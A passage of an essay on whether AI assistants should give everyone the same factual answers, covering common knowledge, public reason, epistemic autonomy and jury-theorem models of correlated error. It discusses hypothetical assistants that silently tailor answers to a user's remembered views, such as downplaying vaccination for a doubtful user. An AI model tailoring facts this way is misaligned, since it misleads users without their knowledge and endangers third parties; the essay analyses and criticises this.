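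He gives three reasons for wanting common experiences. People enjoy many things more when others are enjoying them too. Shared events also give strangers something to talk about. Finally, they help people see one another as fellow citizens, which can lead them to cooperate. Large relief efforts after a disaster, for example, are often possible because millions of people learn about the need at the same time.

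These reasons concern what citizens pay attention to more than whether their information is accurate. Ann may ask her assistant about tariffs while Ben asks his about football, and giving everyone the same answer to the same question would not lead them to think about the same topics. To direct users to common topics as a newspaper's front page does, an assistant would have to bring up public matters they had not asked about, which many of them would find annoying.

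Michael Schudson, a historian of journalism, accepts that a public sphere needs common experience but doubts that the supply is shrinking. In *Shaking Hands*, he argues that people also get it from everyday life, and that shared everyday experience may even be growing. Ann and Ben can both see the price tags in the bicycle shop without reading any news. Sunstein's own figures show that shared experience was already uneven in 2001. More than half of the ten television programmes most popular with African Americans were among the ten least popular with white viewers. Sunstein did not want to make everyone watch the same thing, and he called a degree of plurality highly desirable. In a later interview with the Harvard Gazette, he declined to say that people had become more isolated from diversity, though he still thought it a big problem that many like to isolate themselves. His essay is therefore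 better read as an account of what a democracy would lose without common experiences than as proof that it has lost them.

### Reasons that other people can check

The philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), holds that free institutions naturally produce citizens with conflicting but reasonable religious and moral views, which more information would not reconcile. Since the law binds all of them anyway, he asks people to justify their positions on fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. He calls this public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* states the general requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable to everyone over whom they claim authority.

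The reasons citizens give each other for or against a policy usually contain facts. Suppose Ben wants to scrap the tariff because it has made bicycles more expensive. If he cites the statistics office's survey, Ann can look it up and criticize its methods. If he cites only what his assistant told him, and hers told her something different, she has no particular reason to accept his claim. They can start with different beliefs, but they need an agreed way to check them. Weithman argues in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* (2025) that public deliberation suffers when people have contempt for the truth or for the methods of reaching it.

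In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls allowed citizens to appeal to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial", a line quoted in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement*. But most facts that cause trouble in politics are controversial. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* points out that Rawls never explains when science counts as uncontroversial, or why controversial beliefs and methods should be kept out. If public dispute makes a finding controversial, a party can exclude an inconvenient finding by disputing it. Counting only disputes among scientists would avoid this problem, but citizens would first have to agree on who the scientists are.

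Public reason also has a narrow scope. Rawls applies it mainly to judges, officials and candidates, and to citizens when they decide how to vote on fundamental questions. He explicitly leaves out the media and the private discussions of churches, universities and clubs. A tariff on bicycles would usually be too minor to count as a fundamental question, and a private conversation with a chatbot resembles the discussions he leaves out. His argument therefore gives a minister a strong reason to defend a law with evidence everyone can check, but gives an AI company a much weaker reason to tell all its users the same thing.

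### The flood barrier

The arguments so far have been about talking and judging, but another is about acting and explains why it can matter that people know what others know.

Ann and Ben live next to each other by a river. Each can pay $4,000 toward a flood barrier that would be worth $10,000 to each of them. The builder needs both payments and gives no refunds. The table shows each person's gain or loss in thousands of dollars.

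| | Ben pays | Ben does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pays** | Ann +6, Ben +6 | Ann −4, Ben 0 |
| **Ann does not pay** | Ann 0, Ben −4 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

If Ann thinks Ben will pay with probability p, paying gives her an average of 10p − 4, while keeping her money gives her 0. She should therefore pay only if p is at least 40%. The same goes for Ben.

Suppose that neither Ann nor Ben knew about the flood risk until an assistant warned each of them privately. Both now know that the barrier is worth building. But Ann doesn't know whether Ben has asked about floods, and she puts the chance that he has been warned at 30%. Ben has no reason to pay unless he has been warned, so the chance that he pays is at most 30%, and Ann keeps her money. If Ben reasons the same way, the barrier never gets built, even though both know the risk and both would gain.

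Being fairly sure that the other person knows may not be enough either. Say Ann is 60% sure that Ben has been warned. She also thinks that if he has been warned, there is only a 50% chance that he trusts her to pay. She then puts the chance that he pays at 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, which is still too low. Her decision depends on both what Ben knows and what he thinks she knows.

A public warning gets around this. If an engineer explains the risk at a meeting that both neighbours attend, each sees the other hear it. The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of situation in his 1969 book *Convention*. In his account, a fact becomes common knowledge through some event, such as the meeting, that meets three conditions:

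- Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened.
- The event gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened.
- The event gives everyone reason to believe the fact itself.

A private warning can meet the last condition for each neighbour, but it tells Ann nothing about what Ben has heard.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the economist Michael Chwe uses this idea to explain public ceremonies and some advertising. For example, Apple introduced the Macintosh with a commercial during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with the IBM PC, so it was a better purchase if many other people bought one too. Private letters could have told the same number of people about the machine, but the commercial also let viewers know that millions of others had just heard about it.

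Identical private answers seem to create common knowledge only if people know that others receive them, though this is an inference that nobody has tested with assistants. A company could give every user in the valley the same accurate flood warning and still leave them all unsure what their neighbours know. Publishing the answer or telling users that everyone gets it would help, but Ann would still need some reason to think that Ben had asked and that his assistant had given him the same warning.

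But if Ann believes that her assistant adapts its facts to each user, she can't infer from her own answer what Ben was told, even if their answers are identical. A reputation for tailoring could damage common knowledge even if assistants tailor their answers as little as the Princeton audit found. The answers don't need to match word for word. Ann's could mention her cellar and Ben's his garden, as long as each knew that the other had received the same warning.

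Common knowledge of the risk doesn't guarantee that anyone pays. If each neighbour expects the other to hold back, neither will pay. Common knowledge also isn't always necessary. If Ann got a refund whenever Ben didn't pay, paying could never leave her worse off, so she wouldn't need to know anything about him. A town could also vote to fund the barrier through taxes, and nobody would risk money by being the only one to vote yes. Much of a democracy's ordinary business works this way and doesn't need common knowledge of every fact behind it. The flood-barrier argument is strongest where people must act without such guarantees, as when they evacuate a town, join a protest or resist an official who ignores an election.

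### How far apart are partisans' factual beliefs?

Surveys often suggest that political opponents already believe different facts, which would make all these arguments more urgent. For example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say wrongly that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say wrongly that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues tested whether people believe the partisan answers they give to factual questions. In two experiments, they asked Americans such questions and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently, many participants had been giving answers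 to support their party, and many others had been guessing.

This is reassuring about what people believe, but less so about what they know of one another. If Ann knows that prices rose but tells a pollster that they did not, Ben will read in the newspaper that people like her deny the facts. They would share a belief without knowing it. Researchers who pay for accurate answers would detect the shared belief, but not that Ann and Ben are unaware of it.

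A later study, *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), is less encouraging. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar also paid people for correct answers, but let them search for information first. Payment narrowed the partisan gap only modestly and didn't change which sources people consulted. They concluded that many people sincerely hold false beliefs that flatter their party. The search step makes the study relevant to AI assistants, because people who use them are also looking things up. So the gap in real beliefs is probably smaller than ordinary surveys suggest, but it doesn't disappear when people have a reason to be accurate and the means to check.

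Some of the largest known errors are about the other party's supporters. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues cite a study of what American partisans believe about each other. Republicans thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the real figure was 6%. Democrats thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the real figure was 2%. Summerfield and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce such caricatures unless users prompt them carefully. An assistant could give everyone the same caricature, so consistent answers alone would not correct these errors.

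### The same facts, opposite conclusions

People who accept the same facts may still draw different conclusions. In *Same Facts, Different Interpretations* (2007), Brian Gaines and colleagues surveyed the same group of people several times during the Iraq War. Democrats and Republicans both revised their factual beliefs as events unfolded, including whether US forces had found weapons of mass destruction. But they explained the missing weapons differently, and their opinions of the war stayed far apart. Democrats tended to conclude that Iraq had never had any, while many Republicans thought that Iraq had moved or destroyed them, or that searchers had not found them yet.

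Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. In seven experiments over eleven years, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin gave some participants the correct figure. Those participants lowered their estimates, but their attitudes toward immigration hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the inflated estimates may result from people's attitudes rather than cause them.

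These studies are evidence against the idea that a shared factual baseline will produce political agreement. They are weaker evidence against Arendt's view, since she expected people with the same facts to disagree. The Iraq results also show why it is hard to separate facts from interpretations. People agreed that searchers had found no weapons, but some protected their opinion of the war by believing that Iraq had moved the weapons, which is also a factual claim. A baseline that covered only the failed search would have left out the claim they disagreed about.

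In a better kind of disagreement, which scholars of deliberation call meta-consensus, people disagree about what to do but share an understanding of why they disagree (Flechtner, 2026, *The Deliberative Deficit*). Ann and Ben would have meta-consensus if both accepted that the tariff created jobs and raised prices, and both understood that she cared more about the jobs and he about the prices.

One way to measure this is to compare how similarly two people rate a list of considerations with how similarly they rank the policies. Both similarities run from −1 to 1, and the pair's score is 1 minus twice the difference between them. If Ann and Ben's similarity is −0.5 on both, they disagree about considerations and policies to the same degree, so they get the highest score, 1. If their similarity is 0.5 on considerations but 0 on policies, their score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Flechtner reports that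 researchers have validated this measure in nineteen citizens' assemblies and similar forums, and that it reliably rises when deliberation succeeds.

The measure doesn't show that shared facts are necessary, though. If Ann thinks prices never rose and supports the tariff, while Ben thinks they rose sharply and opposes it, their disagreement is consistent, so they can still get a high score. To find out whether shared facts improve deliberation, researchers would have to measure factual beliefs separately.

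### Do organised groups matter more than agreement?

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that most people take part in politics as members of groups, such as parties, unions, churches and movements, and that much of the debate about AI and democracy wrongly treats citizens as individuals who reason their way to agreement. These groups compete for power, bargain and compromise, and they accept defeat because they expect another chance. Farrell and Han use the term "publics" for groups that form around a shared problem and last long enough to act on it. In their view, a democracy depends more on the strength of its publics than on how much its citizens agree.

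One of their examples is ISAIAH, a coalition of faith and community groups in Minnesota. In 2022, the coalition was building support for a large package of social legislation when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Its progressive Christians were furious, but its Muslim groups and some of its rural members supported the decision. The coalition's leaders had spent years negotiating with one another, and they kept it together. The legislation passed in 2023, when its supporters had a one-vote majority in the state senate. Better information about abortion would not have helped the leaders much, because the members' disagreement was not about facts.

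Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that a society with deep moral disagreements needs fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests and values, and that language models should not be used in its formal decisions. But they think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

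This points to the best reply to Farrell and Han, which is that publics need facts too. They take their idea of a public from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that a public forms when people notice that something affects them all and act together to control it. Noticing the problem means learning a fact, and acting together means expecting others to act, as Ann and Ben must do to get their barrier. If assistants told one neighbour that the flood was a serious danger and the other that it was a minor nuisance, a public might never form.

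Farrell and Han's other main example also supports the reply. When the United States redesigned the rules for allocating donated kidneys, doctors, patients and donor families argued for about ten years over which patients should have priority. They had different values, and not everyone liked the result. But they could compare proposals because analysts simulated who would receive kidneys under each one. People still had to decide which outcome was fair, but all sides could use the same forecasts when they argued about it.

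Farrell and Han say that a party that loses an election will hesitate to give up power if it doubts that its rival would do so after losing. Each party's confidence that the other would accept defeat is hard to maintain unless both know who won and each knows that the other knows it.

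## Does respect for a user's own judgement call for tailored answers?

Respect for people's judgement is a good reason to give them the perspective they ask for, but not to tailor answers without telling them, because they can't correct for a slant they don't know about. Whether it justifies tailoring in the many cases in between depends on what epistemic autonomy involves, and philosophers have two main ideas about that.

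### Thinking independently, or governing one's beliefs well

The more familiar idea of autonomy is that autonomous people form their beliefs independently. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, finds versions of it in Kant, who urged people to use their intelligence without another's guidance, and in the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson, who admired anyone who could stay independent in a crowd. Carter then imagines someone who takes the idea to its extreme. She never trusts anyone uncritically, lets others guide her reasoning or allows their opinions to shape her. She is independent, but she cuts herself off from most of what other people know.

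The other idea is that autonomous people govern their beliefs well, which includes deciding whom to trust. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) defends this idea by starting from self-trust. Ann can't check her memory and reasoning without relying on them, so she has to trust them. But other people have the same faculties, and some use theirs better than she does, so it would be inconsistent to trust only her own. If she carefully judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what a certain person believes than by working it out herself, she should treat that person as an authority. Zagzebski concludes that accepting authority follows from autonomy.

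In Zagzebski's account, if Ann treats an expert as an authority, the expert's belief should replace her own reasons on the question, because she will make more mistakes if she overrules a better judge whenever they disagree. The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that Ann can instead suspend judgement when they disagree, and so avoid believing anything false. Zagzebski replies that the expert can also recommend suspending judgement, and that Ann will still do best by following the expert's advice.

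Carter's own position is close to this. He thinks people must rely on others and on technology, but not so much that they lose their capacity to direct their own thinking. In October 2026, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* page announced a book by Carter and Neil Levy whose subtitle describes independence as a myth. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat both working things out alone and trusting others with good reason as features of autonomy that people can have to different degrees.

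The two ideas lead to different tests for tailoring. If independence matters most, the test is how much of the thinking Ann does herself. An explanation suited to her background helps her follow the evidence, but a ready-made verdict on the tariff does not help, even if she asked for it and everyone else got the same one. If self-government matters most, the test is whether Ann chose the arrangement for good reasons and can still supervise it. She may then accept a verdict from a source she trusts, but she can object to an undisclosed adjustment, even a helpful one.

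### The case for a chosen perspective

People choose whom to trust all the time, as when they subscribe to one newspaper over another or take a moral question to a priest. An assistant that can answer from a chosen perspective extends this freedom to questions for which they have no such adviser. It should appeal even to people who prize independent thinking, because it may also help users reason. Someone who thinks about politics in terms of duties to the poor may spot a weak step more easily in an argument about those duties than in one about economic efficiency.

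In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that giving everyone the same standard answer isn't neutral. If 60% of the people whose ratings train a model prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training favours directness, and the minority gets an assistant that suits it badly. Gârbacea thinks personalization respects people's autonomy to define their own values, whereas a single standard imposes the dominant group's norms. She also calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

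This is plausible for tone and length, but less so for public facts, because one person's tailored answer can affect other people, as in the flood barrier example. Gârbacea concedes that if everyone uses a differently personalized system, shared reality and common knowledge may erode, and collective deliberation may suffer. She proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps accuracy and safety the same for everyone, lets style, tone and emphasis vary, and requires extra safeguards for value-laden topics.

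Gârbacea's argument is weakest on emphasis, which she lets vary between users because she thinks it mainly affects the user. But a choice among true findings can leave two voters with opposite beliefs about a tariff, so much depends on which topics count as value-laden. As evidence of the benefits, she cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text tasks. These gains show that personalization can make a model more useful, but not that it leaves people better informed about politics.

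### Is it paternalistic to refuse?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in a 1991 article of that name. It describes controlling what information people receive in order to improve their beliefs. In his best-known example, a judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury, although they are relevant evidence, because jurors tend to give them too much weight. Goldman thought this kind of control is sometimes justified.

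Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), defines epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, for the good of their own beliefs. He argues that people overestimate their own reliability and so can't be counted on to correct their biases voluntarily. But he thinks interference is justified only if there is good evidence that everyone affected will end up better informed, and if other considerations, such as moral ones, don't weigh against it.

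A company that refuses, for the user's own good, to give a requested perspective fits this definition of paternalism. The company would find it hard to meet the conditions, because a Catholic who wants to know what her church teaches would learn less. Giving her the Catholic perspective and adding the price figures is much easier to defend, because it withholds nothing. If the company refuses to protect other people's common ground, the refusal isn't paternalism and needs a different defence.

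The charge of paternalism also applies to tailoring that nobody requested. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, warns that an assistant might treat some information as too complex, distressing or irrelevant for a particular user. The user could end up in an "epistemic silo" and never meet unfamiliar views. Such tailoring interferes without consulting the user, just as a refusal does. If its real aim is to keep the user coming back, it can't even be defended as serving the user's own good. So someone who objects to paternalism can defend the tailoring that users ask for, but not tailoring in general.

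### What a hidden choice costs the user

Tailoring is requested when the user tells the assistant what to change, and inferred when the assistant decides from memory or other cues. A user who requests tailoring knows something about how the assistant chose its evidence. If Ann asks for the three strongest findings in favour of the tariff, she knows that they are one-sided and can ask for the three strongest against it.

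With inferred tailoring, she has to guess. Suppose Ann thinks there is a chance t that the assistant picked favourable findings whenever it could, and that otherwise it drew three of the six at random. With the same numbers as in the earlier example, the chance of her seeing three favourable findings is:

- if the tariff raised employment: 0.900t + 0.296(1 − t)
- if it did not: 0.320t + 0.037(1 − t)

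She started at even odds, so dividing the upper figure by the lower one gives her new odds.

| Chance that the assistant picked findings to suit her | Her confidence after three favourable findings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 100% | 74% |

If Ann suspects that the assistant picked the findings to suit her, she should be less confident in them, which makes honest answers less useful. Findings drawn at random justify 89% confidence, but if Ann thinks the assistant is as likely as not to have tailored them, she can justify only 77%. If the assistant did tailor them and she suspects nothing, she ends up 89% confident when she should be 74% confident.

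Inferred tailoring also undermines Zagzebski's reason for trusting an authority. Ann defers to her assistant because she thinks it judges better than she does. If the assistant has adjusted its answer to fit opinions of hers that it remembers, she is partly deferring to herself and mistaking her own view for independent confirmation.

Checking an assistant's reputation may not help users judge the answers it tailors to them. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who can't assess the reasons for a claim should assess the reliability of its source. But reviewers usually test an assistant without giving it any information about the user, so their results may not apply to tailored answers.

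A defender of inferred tailoring could reply that all information comes with some hidden selection. Carter makes a similar point about online searches, where people choose from a menu but rarely ask who wrote it or what it leaves out. A uniform answer is also a menu that somebody else wrote, but everyone gets the same one, so a critic who notices an omission can warn all its readers at once. Marchal and colleagues propose that assistants explain on request how they weighed conflicting evidence, though this would help only users who think to ask.

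### When does a chosen source stop being a free choice?

Even a deliberate choice of source can result from manipulation. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes the two phenomena. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices, often because their friends or feeds happen to leave them out. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust anyone who doesn't share the group's core beliefs. Supplying the missing information can break up a bubble, but it may not break up an echo chamber, because members expect outsiders to disagree and take each criticism as proof that their leaders were right.

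Inferred tailoring can easily create a bubble. If the assistant never mentions the price rise, Ann doesn't learn about it, though she would probably believe it if told. An echo chamber is harder to detect from a user's requests, because people inside one also choose their sources deliberately and may reason carefully from what they believe.

One reasonable test is whether anything outside the source could change the person's mind about it. Suppose Ann trusts a consumer magazine because its reviews have matched her own experience, and she would drop it if they stopped matching. Ben trusts a radio host who has told him that every other outlet lies. His main evidence that the host is reliable comes from the host, and any report of the host's mistakes comes from people Ben has learned to ignore. Ben still chooses to tune in every morning, but his choice no longer depends on whether the host is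 right. Zagzebski sets a similar limit for communities, which she thinks are obliged to listen and respond to outside criticism.

An assistant can recognize an echo chamber without knowing how to help someone out of it. Nguyen thinks trust has to come before facts. He describes Derek Black, who grew up as a prominent white nationalist and left the movement after becoming friends with a Jewish fellow student whose dinner invitations Black had accepted. Repeated corrections from outlets Ben distrusts might only confirm what the host told him.

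### A Catholic reading of the tariff

Suppose Ann is Catholic and asks what a Catholic should think of the bicycle tariff. Catholic social teaching stresses both the dignity of work and care for the poor. A faithful answer could weigh the 2,000 new jobs against the extra $20 for people who cycle because they can't afford a car. It would still give the price rise as 5%, as it would for any other user.

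On the self-government view, this request poses no problem. Ann chose the perspective, knows that she is getting it and can ask for another. Someone who values independence would want her to see the evidence and reasoning, so that she doesn't just adopt the conclusion. An answer from her chosen perspective can satisfy both views if it includes that evidence and reasoning.

Zagzebski's account also limits the scope of the request. She defends the teaching authority of the Catholic Church but accepts that a member may conscientiously reject a particular teaching if the Church is no more likely than the member to be right about it. By the same reasoning, Ann can trust the Church about what people owe the poor without trusting it, or an assistant speaking on its behalf, about bicycle prices.

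The greater risk is that the assistant mixes the tailoring a user requests with tailoring it infers. Catholics disagree with one another about trade. If the assistant remembers that Ann votes for the government and so gives her only the Catholic arguments for the government's tariff, she will mistake her own politics for her church's teaching. The assistant could avoid this by telling her where Catholics differ.

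### A remembered doubt about vaccines

In March, Ben tells his assistant that he isn't sure vaccines are safe. In October, he asks how to protect his 75-year-old mother from pneumonia. The assistant draws on the earlier remark and gives an entirely true answer that covers smoking and hand-washing in detail but mentions vaccination only in half a sentence at the end.

Both views of autonomy count against this answer. Ben barely sees the evidence he would need to weigh, and he can't supervise an adjustment he doesn't know about. He may well conclude that vaccination matters little and believe the assistant has independently confirmed his old doubt. The scenario is plausible, since Hagar found that one remembered sentence about distrusting the media made some models cite misleading articles more often, although he tested election questions and not medical ones. Ben's mother also bears the risk,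 though she never used the assistant. Gârbacea would keep safety-critical information the same for everyone, whatever their preferences.

But the assistant can still address the remark. A good doctor who remembers a patient's fear recommends the vaccine and talks about the fear. The assistant could give vaccination its usual place in the answer, remind Ben of what he said in March and explain what is known about side effects. Ben could then tell it if he has since changed his mind.

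It could also silently give Ben extra evidence that vaccines are safe. Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions might allow this if there were good evidence that it left people better informed. It is still objectionable on the self-government view, because Ben doesn't know that his answer differs from other people's. *A Relational Account of Intellectual Autonomy* claims that autonomy requires a sense of one's standing as an equal member of the epistemic community, which Ben might lose if he found out that the assistant had been managing him.

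### A newspaper the user has banned

Ann tells her assistant never to cite a certain national newspaper because she thinks it misreported a strike at her factory. Both views give the assistant grounds to comply, since her request is explicit and she has a specific reason for it. But she has banned only the newspaper, so the assistant can still give her the same facts from other sources. If the newspaper reports that the ministry overcounted the new jobs, the assistant can look for the ministry's own correction and cite that. If no other source has the story, it can tell Ann that an outlet she excluded has published something relevant and let her decide whether to read it.

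Two years later, Ann may have forgotten the instruction. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, helps explain why her original choice doesn't solve the problem. A driver who crashes under the influence of hallucinogenic drugs is responsible if he chose to take them, but not if he was forced to. Carter argues that choosing in advance doesn't make the same difference to knowledge. In Keith Lehrer's example, Mr Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. Carter thinks Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even if he once paid a scientist to experiment on him. Learning how the device works might change that.

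An answer on a screen doesn't force beliefs on anyone, so the comparison with Ann is loose. But asking for the ban doesn't make her any more justified in thinking that nobody has questioned the job figures. She would need to remember the ban and understand what it hides.

The assistant also can't tell why she wants it. If Ben bans the same newspaper because his radio host told him to, he may type the same words. Asking him to justify his distrust would be intrusive, and he would probably have an answer ready.

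### Where the arguments agree and where they conflict

Both views support explaining things in the user's own terms and count against leaving out evidence without the user's knowledge. They conflict over how much checking people have to do themselves. Zagzebski thinks people should form beliefs in a way that would survive careful reflection, but they needn't often stop to reflect on whether it would. On this view, Ann could rely on a chosen perspective for years and remain autonomous.

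Carter worries that people may lose abilities they stop using. He cites simulator tests in which drivers accustomed to satellite navigation were more likely than map readers to pass the same place twice without noticing. If comparing sources is a similar skill, Ann could slowly lose the ability to use her assistant's settings well, even with full control over them. Navigation may be a poor guide to political judgement, though, since people also practise political judgement in arguments with friends and family.

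The conflict is harder if Ann understands what she is doing and wants to hear only good news about the tariff from now on. The argument against paternalism favours doing as she asks. But Gârbacea concedes that autonomy includes the capacity to revise one's preferences, and that a system that satisfies current preferences too well may weaken that capacity. She adds that many people would prefer not to be trapped in a filter bubble, so the assistant could ask Ann whether she is one of them. If Ann says she doesn't mind being in one, the assistant has to choose between respecting her decision and protecting her ability to change it.

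Ann's neighbours also have a stake in the decision. If she asks never to hear about floods, she may be making a choice about her own beliefs, but her neighbour Ben can no longer count on her to know why they both need a barrier.

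## Can one answer for everyone make a society's beliefs worse?

One answer for everyone can make a society's beliefs worse, even if it is more accurate than what most people would otherwise have believed. When people think independently, they make different mistakes, and a vote can cancel many of them out. If they all repeat one source, they share its mistakes, and a vote won't remove them. How much a society loses depends on how accurate the source is and how independently people were thinking before.

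### A vote among 101 people

Suppose 101 people vote on whether the bicycle tariff raised total employment. If each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. If voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same greater-than-50% chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority more reliable until it is almost certain to be right.

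Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three independent voters who are each right two thirds of the time. All three are right with probability 8/27, and exactly two are right with probability 12/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or 74%, which is better than any one voter alone.

Now suppose all 101 people ask an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each person is much better informed than before, but whenever the assistant is wrong, everybody is wrong. The risk of a wrong majority decision therefore rises from about 2% to 10%. This loss affects only decisions people make together. For private ones, such as whether Ben's mother should get a vaccine, being right 90% of the time is better than being right 60% of the time.

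Few people would copy an assistant every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) mentions a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. The table applies that idea to the assistant and assumes that anyone who doesn't copy it uses their own judgement.

| Chance that each person copies the assistant | One person is right | The majority of 101 is right |
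|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 61.5% | 98.6% |
| 20% | 66% | 93.4% |
| 30% | 69% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A little copying helps, because the assistant is usually right and too few people copy it to change the result when it is wrong. Copying becomes dangerous when about one person in six does it. If the assistant is then wrong, the other five sixths are each right 60% of the time, so on average only half of all voters are right. When 30% of people copy the assistant, the group loses nearly all the benefit of its separate judgements, even though most people still judge for themselves.

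Estlund shows that following a leader doesn't have to make people's errors correlated. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters improve from 55% to 60% by partly deferring to that leader. One voter being right still doesn't change the probability that the other is right. But the example works only if the voters disagree with each other more often than chance would predict when the leader is right, and never disagree when the leader is wrong. There is no obvious reason for an AI assistant's users to behave like that.

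*Are good leaders truly good* draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a model of voters and an opinion leader. The jury theorem can fail if the leader is reliable, so a democracy's collective judgement may suffer under a good leader and benefit from a bad one. An accurate assistant could cause the same problem, since people have more reason to follow it.

### How independent are people now?

The 98% in this example assumes full independence, which is unrealistic, so no real group starts there. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other in the voting booth, but it can't remove the influences they already share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, a shared language and shared methods among the common causes that make people right or wrong together. A hot courtroom can also affect every juror's concentration.

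If these common causes mislead people, a larger group can be right less often than a smaller one. Suppose a flawed government report leaves each of the 101 voters with a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then right 2% of the time.

More realistic versions of the theorem therefore limit how often even a huge group can be right. The limit is roughly the probability that the shared evidence points people toward the truth, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence helps 75% of the time, misleads 15% of the time and does neither 10% of the time, even a group of millions of voters will be right only 80% of the time.

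The harm from a common answer therefore depends on what it replaces. Suppose the 101 people all read and believe one newspaper that is right 80% of the time. Switching to the 90% assistant makes both each person and the majority more likely to be right. If they instead split evenly among three such newspapers with independent errors, the majority is right when at least two papers are, which happens 89.6% of the time, so the assistant is still slightly better. With five newspapers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, so switching to the assistant makes it right less often.

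Newspapers share news agencies and press releases, so five newspapers may amount to fewer than five independent sources. When Americans relied on three similar television newscasts, a shared AI assistant would have made their beliefs only slightly less independent. The loss could be greater in a town where people learn about a tariff from their own workplaces.

Voters can also overcount evidence that many of them share. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) identifies this as one of three failures that discussion before a vote can reduce. If Ann and Ben discover that they both got the job figure from the ministry's review, they can count it once, but they can discover this only if the assistant has told them where the figure came from.

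### When people also watch one another

Voters in Condorcet's theorem care only about being right. In many situations people also want to act as others do, which can make them rely on a public source more than its accuracy justifies. The economists Morris and Shin (2002) built the standard model of this problem in *Social Value of Public Information*.

In one example, many bicycle shops must set a price before they know how much the tariff will add to their costs. Each shop wants its price to match the true cost but also to stay close to other shops' prices. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight each shop puts on matching the others. Each shop has a private estimate from its own supplier, and an assistant gives every shop the same public estimate. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means a more accurate estimate. The assistant's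 estimate has precision α, and each supplier's estimate has precision β.

If shops cared only about the truth, they would give the assistant's estimate a weight of α/(α + β). Because they also care about one another, they give it more:

weight on the public estimate = α / (α + β(1 − r))

A shop can't see what other suppliers have said, but it knows that every shop has seen the assistant's estimate. The public number is therefore a better guide to other shops' prices than to the true cost. The other shops reason the same way, which gives each shop another reason to move toward it. Nobody is being foolish, but together they overreact to the assistant's errors. The expected loss, which is the average squared distance between the prices and the truth, is:

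loss = (α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))²

The table uses r = 0.75 and β = 16. If we measure prices in hundreds of dollars, a supplier's estimate is typically off by $25.

| Public estimate | Its typical error | Weight its accuracy justifies | Weight shops give it | Expected loss | Typical error in shops' prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.0625 | $25 |
| α = 2 | $71 | 11% | 33% | 0.083 | $29 |
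| α = 8 | $35 | 33% | 67% | 0.0625 | $25 |
| α = 12 | $29 | 43% | 75% | 0.051 | $23 |

Prices are less accurate with a weak public estimate than with none, but more accurate with a strong one. The weak estimate would also have made prices more accurate if shops had given it the 11% weight its accuracy warranted, reducing the loss to 0.056.

Morris and Shin assume that matching other shops has no value for society as a whole, because one shop's gain in this guessing game is another's loss. That may be reasonable for price-setting or stock markets, but with the flood barrier, both neighbours benefit if they act together. The model therefore leaves out the main advantage of giving everyone the same flood warning.

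The model can also understate the harm. If society cares about the average price instead of each shop's price, the suppliers' independent errors largely cancel out across many shops, while the assistant's error, which all the shops share, remains. The best policy is then to give the assistant very little weight. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic, since suppliers' errors would in practice have common causes too.

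### Is the harmful range realistic?

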